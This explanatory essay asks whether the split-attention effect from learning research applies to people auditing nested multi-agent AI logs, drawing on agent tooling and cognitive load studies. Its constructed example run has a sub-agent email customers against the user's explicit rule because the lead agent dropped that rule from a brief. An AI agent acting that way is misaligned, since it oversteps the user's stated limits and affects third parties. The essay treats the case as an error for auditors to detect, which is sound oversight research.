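# Split Attention and the Auditing of Hierarchical AI Agent Plans and Logs

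## Agent plans, sub-agent logs and the limits of working memory

Research on learning has found that when material makes sense only as a whole, people do worse if its parts are shown in separate places than if they are joined. This is called the split-attention effect. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web search or a file editor, repeatedly until it has finished a task. Many systems divide a large task among several agents, each of which leaves its own record. An auditor, meaning anyone who checks an agent's plan or work, then has to fit these records together. It is an open question whether the split-attention effect carries over from students with textbooks to these auditors. No known study has given human auditors the same agent run in both nested and flat form, so the case that it does rests partly on related research, such as studies of process diagrams.

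### How an agent run becomes a tree

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a system in which a lead agent divides a task among sub-agents. The lead agent plans how to answer the user's question and saves the plan outside its context window (the text a model can take into account at one time), because the system cuts that text once it passes 200,000 tokens, or word pieces. It then creates sub-agents, usually three to five at once, and sends each a brief. The sub-agents search, judge what they find and report back. The lead agent combines the reports and either creates more sub-agents or stops, and a final agent matches the statements in the finished text to their sources. When Anthropic's engineers asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system found the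 answers by splitting the job among sub-agents, while a single agent, searching step by step, failed.

Anthropic found that a lead agent's brief to a sub-agent needs to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. In early versions, the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Each of these three records could look reasonable on its own, so a reader has to compare them to see that the work was poorly divided.

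Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, passes very little information between agents. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, an ordinary sub-agent starts without the conversation that led to its task or the results of the lead agent's tools. It has the brief, its own standing instructions, a set of tools and, in most cases, the project's instruction file. Only its final message goes back to the lead agent, which may summarize it again when answering the user, so the user may be reading a summary of a summary. The one exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, though it too returns only its result.

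Sub-agents can create their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, and instructions can get lost between layers. Two of Claude Code's built-in sub-agents, which explore code and help with planning, start without the project's instruction file, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that these sub-agents must follow. Its example is a rule to ignore a directory called "vendor". If nobody restates that rule and the sub-agent reads the directory, nothing in its own record looks wrong, because its actions are consistent with its brief. An auditor has to compare the sub-agent's log with the project's instruction file to see the breach.

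The complete record of such a run, called the trace, contains its plans, messages, tool calls and results, and has the shape of a tree. The user's request and the lead agent's plan form the root. Each brief starts a branch, which contains the sub-agent's tool calls, their results and any further branches. Each report goes back to the agent that wrote the brief.

### What the auditor has to do

Sometimes the auditor has to review a plan before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, but in most sessions it cannot edit the project's source until the user agrees. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the user can approve the plan and let the agent work, approve it but still check every edit, or ask for more planning. With no edits to inspect yet, the auditor has to judge whether the parts of the plan would together do what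 the user requested, and whether the plan leaves out anything necessary.

After the run, the auditor compares the outcome with the request, and may also want to know whether the agent reached it by an acceptable route. Claude Code has a setting that applies file edits without a prompt, so that the user can review them later. In recent versions, sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code start by default in an "auto mode", where a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic warns that this mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. Because users approve fewer steps during the run, a larger share of human checking involves reviewing the plan beforehand and the record afterwards.

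The most laborious task is finding where a run went wrong. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of five agents: an orchestrator that plans and directs, and four specialists that write code, run code, read files and browse the web. One test question was how many at bats the Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that season. The team exchanged 71 messages, totalling 6,368 words in the raw log, and gave a wrong answer. On a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, it exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words and was wrong again. A reader can check the final answer quickly, but finding the message where the error entered means reading back through the exchange, because a later agent may have reasoned correctly from a wrong figure.

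Anthropic met the same difficulty with its research system. Users complained that agents missed obvious information, and the engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad search query, a poor choice of source or a broken tool. They could diagnose such failures systematically only after they added full tracing. But traces take time to read. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) call the record of a long run a "messy transcript" and point out that studying it uses up some of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

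### What current tools show by default

Claude Code's main transcript shows each delegation as one row, with the sub-agent's name and a few words about its task. To see more, a reader has to open the sub-agent's own transcript, which Claude Code keeps in a separate file and deletes after 30 days by default. While sub-agents are running, a panel below the prompt shows them as a tree, with a count beside each one that has others beneath it. A sub-agent that finishes successfully disappears from the panel immediately. Anthropic presents this design as an advantage because it keeps the bulky output of a test run or a search out of the main conversation.

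Other tools read traces in a shared format. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, now has conventions for AI agents. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, which can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's May 2026 post *Inside the LLM Call* describes a run of Microsoft's Copilot assistant in VS Code. The top span covers the agent's whole run, and every call to the model or to a tool is a span beneath it. Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* shows a sub-agent's run nested under the tool call that started it. Claude Code nests its sub-agents similarly, though Anthropic still labels the feature a beta.

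These trees show an auditor which agent delegated to which, but they may hold very little else. Under the default settings in that walkthrough, Copilot records model names, token counts and the duration of each step, but omits prompts and tool arguments because they may contain sensitive data. An auditor can then see that a sub-agent ran for 40 seconds and called a tool six times, but not what it was asked to do. Rearranging the display can't supply this missing content, so the problem is separate from split attention. OpenTelemetry notes that even when content is recorded, many viewers display it as raw JSON, a data format whose many brackets and quotation marks make it hard for people to read.

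Nested views, in which the reader opens a separate branch or pane for each sub-plan or sub-agent, are thus common but not universal. Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who had their programs print every message to the console, saved the output as a single text file and read it from top to bottom, which they found cumbersome. Such a file is a flat log, which puts all events in one stream, usually in order of time.

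### Working memory and two kinds of load

Layout probably matters because working memory, the store in which a person holds and combines information for a few seconds, is limited. Someone who repeats a phone number under their breath until they have dialled it is using working memory. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. An item can be a familiar group, so 1066 may count as one date rather than four digits, but the capacity is still small on any estimate.

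John Sweller, an educational psychologist, built cognitive load theory on this limit in the late 1980s. Load is the demand that a task makes on working memory, and the theory separates it by origin. Intrinsic load comes from the material itself: multiplying 47 by 68 in one's head is harder than adding 2 and 2, however clearly someone has printed the sum. Extraneous load is mental effort that comes from how the material is presented. A recipe with the quantities on one page and the steps overleaf makes the cook turn back and forth, although the dish is no harder to make. (Older versions of the theory add germane load, the effort that goes into building lasting knowledge. A later revision no longer counts it separately.)

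Intrinsic and extraneous load both use the same limited working memory. An awkward layout may therefore do a good deal of harm in a difficult task but no measurable harm in an easy one, which leaves capacity to spare.

In this theory, the intrinsic difficulty of material depends largely on element interactivity, which is how many pieces of information a person must consider at once to understand any of them. A person can enter five colleagues' birthdays in a diary one at a time, but has to consider all five calendars together to find an hour when everyone can meet.

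Questions about an agent run differ in the same way. A local question, such as whether a sub-agent's test command failed, can be answered from one part of the record. Checking whether two sub-agents converted the same invoice at different exchange rates is a global question, because it requires several parts together. Each conversion may be correct at its own rate, and the error is only that the rates differ. The auditor has to compare the two rates however they are displayed, so the comparison is intrinsic load. If the rates sit in different branches, the display adds extraneous load, because the auditor must also close one branch, remember its figure, find the right place in the other and recall why the figure mattered.

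### The two opposing claims

This leads to the claim under examination, that nesting may make some errors harder to find because it separates facts that an auditor must combine. This applies especially to errors that no single branch reveals. The problem is called fragmentation, because relevant details are spread across parts that the reader must find and put together. The claim relies on classroom experiments on split attention, which mostly measured how well people learned from a page or a screen. Finding a fault in a log is a different task.

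The opposing claim is that hierarchy makes long records manageable, because a tree hides detail that doesn't matter to the question at hand and makes the overall pattern easier to see. Someone who wants to know which of six sub-agents touched a database can look at six rows and open one instead of scrolling through 90 messages. A long flat log also burdens memory, because two related events may be thousands of words apart with unrelated material in between. Industry practice leans toward hierarchy. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a nested tree of model and tool calls as the backbone of agent observability, the practice of recording what agents do so that people can inspect it.

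That practice is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the branches in agent systems were not designed for human readers. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares sub-agents to browser tabs, where a side issue can be pursued without losing the main thread, but their purpose is to keep the model's context clear. Files and half-finished ideas fill the context window, slow the model's responses and raise the cost. A division that suits a model's context window may or may not suit a person who has to reconstruct the run later. Someone comparing prices across a dozen browser tabs has an uncluttered page in front of them but needs figures from the other tabs.

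The two claims hardly conflict on local questions, since both allow that a clearly labelled branch can save the auditor time. Their predictions differ for global questions. If fragmentation dominates, auditors with a nested view should take longer and miss more errors than those with a flat log. If abstraction dominates, auditors should find the right branches sooner with the overview than by searching the flat log.

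## The classroom experiments and the conditions they found

The case for fragmentation rests on experiments about learning. In the mid-1980s, Sweller and Graham Cooper found that students often learned algebra better by studying worked examples, which show a problem with its full solution, than by solving similar problems themselves. Tarmizi and Sweller then tried worked examples in geometry and found no such advantage.

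*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) describes how Tarmizi and Sweller found the reason in a series of experiments published in 1988. In the third experiment, students learned to use two theorems about circles. One group practised by solving problems. The other group had the same amount of time and received six pairs of similar problems, with a full solution to the first problem in each pair. Both groups then took a test of three problems. The students who had studied the worked examples did no better on any measure, and they took longer over the test problems than those who had only practised. Tarmizi and Sweller concluded that the guidance had "actually retarded learning".

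The researchers suspected that the layout of the examples was at fault. A geometry example traditionally has a diagram with the solution underneath, and neither is much use without the other. For the last two experiments, the researchers wrote the solution steps into the diagram and kept the rest of the design nearly the same. Ayres and Sweller report in *The Split-Attention Principle in Multimedia Learning* that students with these integrated examples made fewer errors and worked faster than students who had practised by solving problems. Atkinson and colleagues report that they also learned more than students with examples in the traditional layout.

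### One geometry problem in two layouts

A simple problem shows what the change of layout does. Triangle ABC has an angle of 45° at A and 65° at B. The side BC continues past C to a point D, and the student has to find angle ACD, which lies outside the triangle. A textbook would print the diagram with two lines beneath it:

1. Angle ACB = 180° − angle BAC − angle ABC = 180° − 45° − 65° = 70°, because the angles of a triangle add up to 180°.
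2. Angle ACD = 180° − angle ACB = 180° − 70° = 110°, because BCD is a straight line.

To follow the first line, the student reads "angle ACB", keeps the three letters in mind, finds them in the diagram and works out that they mean the angle at C, inside the triangle. She does the same for BAC and ABC while remembering what she wanted them for, and then has to find her place in the text again. In the second line she has to match two more labels to their angles, including ACB, which she may have forgotten by then. She learns no geometry from making these five matches.

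In the integrated layout, "(1) 180° − 45° − 65° = 70°" is in the corner at C and "(2) 180° − 70° = 110°" is just outside it. The position of each calculation shows which angle it is about, so the student doesn't need the letters. She still has to understand why a triangle's three angles add up to 180° and why the second step depends on the result of the first. In cognitive load theory, the effort of understanding this is intrinsic load, which is the same in both layouts, and the effort of making the five matches is extraneous load.

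### From geometry to text about text

Researchers soon found similar results in other school subjects and in technical material. Ward and Sweller (1990) gave high school physics classes worked examples as homework. The usual examples, which kept the formulas apart from the steps that substitute the known values, did poorly. Examples with everything in one place worked better than both the usual ones and ordinary problem solving. Sweller and three colleagues found the same year that the effect wasn't limited to worked examples. Explanatory notes about coordinate geometry also worked better inside the diagram than below it. Chandler and Sweller extended the finding to electrical circuits in 1991.

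Most of this research paired words with pictures, whereas an agent's log is mostly words that refer to other words. An experiment in Chandler and Sweller (1992), *The split-attention effect as a factor in the design of instruction*, comes closer to that case. It used research reports in psychology and education, which conventionally separate passages that refer to each other (an experiment's results, for instance, may make little sense without its method). In the laboratory, students with integrated reports spent less time reading and still did better on the test questions. The paper also compared integrated and conventional instructions for an engineering programming language in a normal training environment, and the integrated group did better there too.

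The distance between the sources can be quite small. Ayres and Sweller describe an experiment by Moreno and Mayer (1999) in which students learned how lightning forms. One group saw short explanations at the bottom of the screen, under the diagram, and another saw them next to the part they explained. The second group remembered more and was better at applying what it had learned. An earlier lightning experiment, by Mayer and three colleagues in 1995, is harder to interpret because the layouts differed in more than position. One group had a 600-word text with illustrations on the facing page, and the other had the text and illustrations in separate booklets. The first group did better at solving problems afterwards, but only its illustrations had labels and captions.

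### When joining the sources doesn't help

The effect depends on how the sources relate to each other. In the geometry problem, the text refers to angles that only the diagram shows, and the diagram alone contains no solution, so neither can be understood without the other. By contrast, if a circuit diagram clearly shows every connection and a text lists the same connections, a student who understands the diagram gains nothing from the text.

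Chandler and Sweller tested materials like this in 1991 and in later work. They found that a diagram alone could teach students more than the same diagram with the text written into it. Psychologists call this the redundancy effect. People do worse when a source they can understand alone comes with material that repeats it. They spend effort matching two sources that contain the same information. Putting the text inside the diagram may make this worse, because the text is then harder to skip. The remedy is to delete one of the sources. Ayres and Sweller warn designers against routinely moving all text into a diagram and advise them to work out first how the sources are related.

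Element interactivity also has to be high, as researchers discovered by teaching people to use computers. In 1994 Sweller and Chandler tested two ways of teaching a program for designing and manufacturing parts. One group used a manual and a computer, and had to move between the page, the keyboard and the screen. The other group had only a manual, with pictures of the screen and keyboard and the instructions written into them. The second group did better on a later test that included using the real equipment.

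In 1996, Cerpa, Chandler and Sweller tested whether this result arose simply because paper is a better medium than a screen. They put integrated instructions for a spreadsheet program on the screen, inside the program itself. Students who learned this way did better than students with a manual and a computer, so paper was not the explanation. They did better only on the harder questions, such as how to create a formula, and the two groups did equally well on how to select a row. Selecting a row is a single action that a person can learn in isolation, but a formula makes sense only when the learner considers the cells, the operation and the result together.

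Whether these conditions hold depends partly on the reader. A knowledgeable student may understand the diagram without the text, and an integrated layout can then be no better than a separated one, or even worse. In Mayer's 1995 experiment, only students who knew little about the weather benefited from the integrated layout.

### How large the effect is

By 2006 researchers had completed more than 50 studies. Paul Ginns pooled them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which covered separation in both space and time. Ayres and Sweller give his average effect as 0.85. Schroeder and Cenkci (2018) limited their later meta-analysis, *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments*, to separation in space. They combined 58 comparisons involving 2,426 participants and found an average effect of 0.63.

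Both figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread around their average. On a test with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, an effect of 0.63 would raise the average to about 66. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with integrated material would then do better than about 74% of the students with separated material, or about 80% if the effect were 0.85. Both effects are substantial by the standards of educational research, but the two groups' scores still overlap a good deal. With an effect of 0.63, a randomly chosen student with integrated material would outscore a randomly chosen student with separated material about two times in three.

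The averages also combine different situations. Zhang, de Koning and Paas (2024) point out in *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* that Schroeder and Cenkci found the effect both on paper and on computers, but that it was larger on paper. People who audit agents nearly always read on a screen. The benefit may also be narrow. In *Cognitive Load Theory and Mathematics Learning*, Aditomo (2009) reviewed experiments by Mwangi and Sweller in which primary school children studied arithmetic word problems. Integrated examples helped the children with problems equivalent to those they had studied, but not with problems that had the same structure in a different form. In one of the experiments, the integrated examples gave no benefit.

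### Recent experiments that found no effect

Several newer experiments have failed to find the effect, including one that used materials that had produced it before. Johnson and Mayer had shown in 2012 that students understood a short explanation of car brakes better when the text was next to the relevant parts of the picture. Cammeraat, Rop and de Koning (2020), in *The influence of spatial distance and signaling on the split-attention effect*, repeated the comparison online with 140 adults. Each person saw the text integrated with the picture, separated from it, or separated but with matching words and parts in the same colour. They then answered questions that went beyond the text, such as what might have gone wrong if the brakes failed. The average scores were 2.10 points for the integrated version, 2.00 for the coloured one and 1.86 for the plain separated one. The theory predicts this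 order, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a Bayesian analysis, the scores were about 12 times more likely if the version made no difference than if it did.

Zhang and colleagues had a puzzle of their own to solve. In two earlier studies with the same text and picture, they had found the effect on a large sheet of paper, slightly bigger than A3, but not on an A4 page. They thought that a small page might crowd an integrated picture so much that searching it became difficult, which would cancel the benefit. To test this, they had 146 university students study a picture of the nephron, the working unit of the kidney, with an explanatory text. The students had 12 minutes at a 22-inch monitor. Each saw either the separated or the integrated version, in either a large or a small size. They then matched terms to parts of the picture and answered comprehension questions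 that required both the picture and the text. The average scores were:

| Test | Large, separated | Large, integrated | Small, separated | Small, integrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching terms (out of 10) | 6.14 | 5.27 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Comprehension (out of 24) | 10.43 | 10.03 | 9.16 | 9.89 |

Neither the layout nor the size made a significant difference, and in three of the four comparisons the integrated group had the slightly lower average. The sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.63 more than nine times in ten. But the comprehension test was hard. Each question had four possible answers, so a student who guessed every answer would have scored about 6. With averages of only 9 or 10, any benefit from a better layout would have been harder to detect.

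Zhang and colleagues suggest that the move from paper to screen may explain why the effect disappeared. Their text was also divided into segments and their picture had labels, which may have made the two easy to match even in the separated version. Another possibility is that students with plenty of time can overcome a poor layout, but this is less convincing for the brakes experiment, where participants had only 50 seconds for the picture and its 73 words.

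These failures do not overturn the meta-analyses, which draw on far more people, but they make it unsafe to assume that any given separated display will cause measurable harm. Ayres and Sweller call the effect "robust" and "easily demonstrated", but Sweller founded the theory, and Cammeraat and colleagues ended up doubting how robust the effect is.

### Distance, search or load

Researchers also disagree about why separation sometimes does harm. Sweller attributes the extraneous load to searching for the parts that match. Researchers have tested each step of this explanation, with mixed results.

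Pouw, Rop and colleagues (2019), in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect*, varied the distance between sources in three experiments. If distance itself were the problem, moving the sources further apart should make performance worse. In the first experiment, people had to combine two pictures while also doing a second task that used visual working memory. At greater distances they did worse on the second task but combined the pictures just as quickly. In the second experiment, which used a picture and a text, greater distance slowed people down but did not affect the second task. The third experiment used realistic learning material about the nervous system. Readers of the separated versions moved their eyes between text and picture less often than readers of the integrated version, but a larger gap did not reduce these movements further. All the groups learned equally well.

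Cammeraat and colleagues also varied distance in their first experiment, with 107 psychology students and the same material about brakes. The gap between text and picture was either 10 pixels or 410, the largest that kept the material readable on a 24-inch screen. The students with the larger gap did no worse on any test and didn't report more effort.

However, the distance between two sources does change how people look at them. Bauhoff, Huff and Schwan (2012) asked people to find differences between two pictures of a mechanical clock. Ayres and Sweller report that when the pictures were further apart, people looked back and forth less often and looked longer each time. The researchers inferred that people were memorizing more at each look so that they could look back less often. Of all these tasks, the clock comparison is the most similar to an auditor's comparison of two records. It suggests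 that an auditor whose records are far apart will check them against each other less often and rely more on memory.

The evidence that search matters is stronger. Florax and Ploetzner (2010) kept a text separate from its diagram but divided it into short, numbered segments and put the same numbers at the matching places in the diagram. Students learned as much from this version as from an integrated one, and more than from an undivided text. Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller (1999) had students click on a passage about an electrical circuit, which made the relevant parts of the diagram change colour. This also worked better than plain text below the diagram. Both studies left the text and diagram where they were and only made the matching parts easier to find. Such aids don't always work. In Cammeraat and colleagues' first experiment, matching colours helped students name the coloured parts of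 the brakes but did not improve their understanding.

Hiding text isn't necessarily harmful either. Bétrancourt and Bisseret (1998) placed explanations inside a diagram but hid each one until the reader clicked on it. Readers did better with these pop-ups than with text beside the diagram, and as well as with text that was always visible inside it. In a similar experiment by Erhel and Jamet (2006), pop-ups were better than always-visible text inside the diagram on some measures, including drawing inferences. Like a branch of a nested view, a pop-up hides detail until the reader asks for it, but it opens next to the thing it explains.

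The claim about load is the weakest part of Sweller's explanation. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, reviewed 41 comparisons in which researchers had measured load. The measurements mostly did not show that integrated layouts reduce extraneous load or significantly affect any other kind. The newer experiments had similar results. Cammeraat and colleagues' online participants rated their effort on a scale from 1 to 9, and the ratings of 7.33 for the integrated version and 7.67 for the separated one did not differ significantly.

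One weakness of this evidence is that both this experiment and that of Zhang and colleagues relied on ratings people gave after studying. People may not be good at judging the strain on their working memory, let alone at telling its causes apart. A second task, like the one in the first experiment by Pouw and colleagues, measures the strain more directly, and in that experiment greater distance did increase it.

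Schroeder and Cenkci propose that integrated layouts work by encouraging people to connect the sources, not by sparing them effort. The eye movements in the third experiment by Pouw and colleagues fit this idea, since people looked back and forth more when text and picture were together. The extra looking did not improve their scores, however. If the idea is right, readers might do well with separated sources as long as something prompts them to make the connections. Roodenrys and colleagues (2012) taught students to make them by circling the key information in both sources, joining it with arrows and numbering the steps. According to Ayres and Sweller, these students learned as much as students given a ready-made integrated version and more than students given an ordinary separated one, and they could use the technique on new material. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right,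 because arrows and numbers also reduce searching.

The best way to help a person check a record depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem is searching for related events, links between them could help even if the events stay far apart. If people mainly fail to connect the events, a list of comparisons to make might help as much as a new display.

### Separation in time

Related information can also be separated in time. Baggett (1984) showed college students a film in which the voiceover was either in sync with the pictures or came 7, 14 or 21 seconds before or after them. Ayres and Sweller report that students remembered most when the two were in sync or when the pictures came 7 seconds before the words. They remembered less when the gap was longer or when the words came first, even by 7 seconds.

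Mayer and Anderson (1991) found the same kind of disadvantage with an animation of a bicycle pump. Students who heard the explanation while watching solved problems better afterwards than students who heard it first and then watched in silence. In a second study a year later, students who received the explanation and the animation one after the other, in either order, did no better than students given no instruction. Mayer and Sims (1994) also found an advantage for simultaneous presentation, but only among students with high spatial ability, so separation may not harm all students equally.

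How much a person has to remember across the gap seems to matter more than the gap itself. Moreno and Mayer (1999) divided an explanation of lightning into 16 short pieces and alternated the narration and the animation, one piece at a time. These students did about as well as those who heard and saw everything together, presumably because each piece of narration was only a line or two long and easy to keep in mind until the matching pictures appeared.

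The problem is probably smaller for someone reading a log than these experiments suggest. A learner who misses something in speech or animation cannot get it back, whereas a reader can return to an earlier line. But separating written material in time can also hinder learning. In the 1990 work by Sweller and his colleagues, one group learned to program a machine from two sets of written instructions, one after the other, and another group learned from a single set that combined them. The second group needed less time and scored higher on tests.

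Agent records can separate related events in both ways, whether the reader moves between branches or scrolls through a flat log.

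## One agent run shown three ways

The following run is a constructed example. A software company has overcharged some customers. A user asks a lead agent to correct the invoices and notify the account managers, and tells it not to email customers. The lead agent hands the work to three sub-agents. Sub-agent A corrects the invoices, B works out who needs to know, and C sends the notices. Each of the four agents logs 10 events, where an event is a message or a tool call with its result. The run has 40 events in total, fewer than either run that Epperson and colleagues describe.

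The lead agent logs events 1 to 7 and 38 to 40. A and B work at the same time, so their events alternate from 8 to 27, with A's on the even numbers and B's on the odd ones. C starts when B has finished and logs events 28 to 37. Four events make up the error:

- Event 1, lead agent: the user says not to email customers.
- Event 6, lead agent: the brief to B asks for a contact list of "everyone affected" and omits the rule.
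- Event 19, B: B writes a contact list, which consists of customers.
- Event 33, C: C emails the people on the list.

None of these events looks wrong on its own. B's list matches its brief. C had instructions to email whoever was on B's list, which would have been harmless if the list had named account managers. An auditor needs events 1, 19 and 33 to see that the run broke the rule, because the entry for the email gives only the name of the contact file. She also needs event 6 to see why the run broke it.

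### What the auditor opens, passes over and remembers

In the nested view, the lead agent's pane starts open and the other three start closed. The auditor reads the rule, passes over four events and reaches the brief to B. She opens B's pane and passes over five events before the contact list, then opens C's pane and passes over five more before the email. In all, she opens two panes and passes over 14 events. By the time she reaches the email, she has left the panes that hold the rule, the brief and the list, so she has to remember them or go back. This is the best case, in which she skips A's pane and stops at the right event in each of the others.

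The flat log has nothing to open. All four events are in one stream: the brief comes 5 events after the rule, the list 13 events after the brief, and the email 14 events after the list. The auditor passes 29 unrelated events between them and has the same three facts to remember. If her screen shows 12 events at a time, the rule and the brief fit on it together, but the brief scrolls off before the list appears, and the list scrolls off before she reaches the email.

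In the integrated view the four events are next to each other, so she can see them all at once without having to open or skip anything. Whatever the display, she still has to understand that a rule given to one agent also covers an email sent by another.

The auditor may also have a local question, such as what happened when B tested the script that picks out the people affected. B ran this test before it wrote the list, and the result is in event 17. With the nested view, the auditor opens B's pane and reads its fifth event. With the flat log, she passes over 16 events unless she searches for the word "test". The integrated view of the email error leaves out event 17 because the test has nothing to do with that error. Someone would have to build another view, containing only event 17, for this question.

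| Question | What the auditor does | Nested view | Flat log | Integrated view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the run obey the rule, and if not, why? | Panes to open | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| | Unrelated events to pass over | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| | Earlier facts to remember at event 33 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Did B's script pass its test? | Panes to open | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | Unrelated events to pass over | 4 | 16 | 0, in a view built for this question |
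| | Earlier facts to remember at event 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A question that seems to concern one part of a log may depend on other parts. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a function, passed its tests, then identified a case it had missed, changed the function and tested it again. Its closing message mentioned one passing run. If B had edited its script after event 17, the auditor would need both the edit and the test result to know whether the final script worked.

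### A flat log is not an integrated view

To answer the global question, the auditor has to open more entries in the nested view and skip past more entries in the flat log. Both displays separate events that she needs to see together, so according to the theory, a flat log is better only when it puts those events closer together than the nested view does.

In this run, the tree may not bring the related events closer together. An auditor who reads every pane in full, in the order lead agent, A, B, C, meets the four events with gaps of 5, 20 and 10, so the chain spans 35 events, compared with 32 in the flat log. If she can tell from A's label that she can skip it, the gaps shrink to 5, 10 and 10, and the chain spans 25 events.

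A different error would reverse the result. Suppose A corrects a customer's name at event 18 and B copies the old name at event 19. The flat log shows these events on consecutive lines, while the nested view puts them in separate panes, where each looks normal. Chronological order helps auditors find timing errors, such as two agents using the same file at once, but it is poorly suited to finding an instruction that an agent drops early and that starts to matter much later.

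Programmers have a similar problem in code review, where one person checks another's changes before they go into a shared program. GitHub, the most familiar code review site, shows all the changed files in one alphabetical stream, so two files that depend on each other can be far apart. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) summarize their earlier survey of 1,355 developers, in which only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best and 57.6% said it made them switch context more. The survey collected opinions, so it doesn't establish that alphabetical order made reviewers miss more bugs.

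Kim and colleagues use a language model to build an integrated view. The model groups the events in a run's record and draws labelled links between them, such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a statement in the agent's final report and follow the links back to the evidence. In the constructed run, such links would lead from C's email to the contact list and from the list to B. Tracing the problem from there to the user's rule is harder, because the rule should have shaped the brief but did not. The model would have to detect that the rule applied before it could show the rule and the brief together. Kim and colleagues warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so their interface keeps the original records available. They illustrate the system with two example runs and have not tested it with reviewers.

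The zeros in the table hold only if someone has already picked out the four events that matter, which is a large part of the audit.

### Seven predictions

If the split-attention effect carries over to auditing, experiments with human auditors should give the following results.

1. On global questions, auditors with an integrated view should find more errors, or find them sooner, than auditors with a nested view or a flat log. The central claim would be in trouble if all three groups did equally well on questions hard enough to leave room for improvement.
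2. Whether a flat log beats a nested view on a global question should depend on where the related events are. The flat log should win when they are close in time but in different branches. The nested view should win when they are far apart in time and clear labels lead to the right branches. A steady advantage for either display, whatever the gaps, would count against this.
3. On local questions, a nested view with clear labels should be at least as quick and accurate as a flat log. It would count against this if auditors opened the right branch first and still did worse.
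4. The advantage of an integrated view should grow with element interactivity, here the number of events that the auditor must consider together. An advantage just as large for one event as for four would suggest another cause, such as a tidier page.
5. As runs get longer, auditors with a flat log should miss more global errors, because more unrelated events come between the related ones. Auditors with an integrated view should hardly be affected. Equal detection in runs of 40 and 400 events would count against this, and so would an equal decline with both displays, which would point to fatigue.
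6. Auditors who know the agent system well should lose less from separation than newcomers, because they know where to look and can remember a familiar sequence as one item. The prediction fails if they lose just as much.
7. Links between related events in different panes should recover much of the benefit of an integrated view. If auditors followed the links and did no better, then searching for related events was not the main difficulty.

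### Looking back instead of remembering

The analogy behind these predictions has an obvious weakness. Most of the classroom experiments tested students after they had given the material back, whereas an auditor keeps the record in front of her. She can reopen B's pane instead of remembering the contact list, so separation should be less harmful for her than for the students.

Some laboratory tasks are closer to an audit in this respect. Inamdar and Pomplun (2003), in *Comparative Search Reveals the Tradeoff between Eye Movements and Working Memory Use*, showed students two columns of 20 coloured shapes and asked whether the columns were identical. A student could see the shapes only in the column she was looking at. In the second experiment, with eight students, the shapes also stayed hidden for a moment after each switch between columns. On trials where the columns matched and the student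 said so, the averages were:

| Delay after each switch | Switches per trial | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9 | 12.3 seconds |
| Half a second | 12.6 | 22.7 seconds |
| One second | 11.4 | 30.5 seconds |

With the one-second delay, the students switched less and memorized more at each look. Waiting accounts for about 11 of the 18 extra seconds, and longer looks for the rest. The error rate did not change significantly, and was 4.2% both with no delay and with the longest delay. When people can look back, separation may slow them down without making them less accurate.

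That depends on whether they look back. In *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, Gray and Fu (2004) asked 72 students to program a simulated video recorder to record television shows. One group could see each show's time, day and channel throughout. A second group had to click a grey box to uncover each detail, and a third memorized the details before starting. Everyone could check the details at any point, yet the first two groups made more mistakes than the group that had memorized them. Students often relied on imperfect memory instead of checking, even though Gray and Fu estimate that a glance took half a second and a click took 1 to 1.5 seconds.

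The group with the grey boxes had the worst average, as one would expect if a click discourages checking. But on the main measure, the number of attempts a student needed to program a show correctly, the difference between this group and the one with visible details was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people neglect easily available information than that hiding it behind a click makes matters worse. It is also weak evidence against the flat log, where every event is available without a click but the auditor may not bother to scroll up. Morgan, Patrick and colleagues point out in *Improving Memory after Interruption* that opening documents and emails takes the same kind of effort in ordinary work.

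### Searching for an unknown error

The other difference between learning and checking works in the opposite direction. A student knows that the text explains the diagram, but an auditor doesn't know whether there is an error, what kind it might be or where. Inamdar and Pomplun's students had a line joining each shape to its partner in the other column, so they never had to work out which shapes to compare. In the constructed run, nothing joins event 33 to event 1, so an auditor who never thinks of comparing them will not look back, however little effort it would take.

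Research on reading suggests how a careful person could miss such an error. According to *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, a reader notices a contradiction only if the earlier statement is still in working memory when they reach the later one. Another study of children, *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, cites evidence that contradictions are harder to detect when the conflicting statements are not adjacent. Adults who read logs for a living are presumably better than children at detecting contradictions, but 31 events separate the rule from the email in this log.

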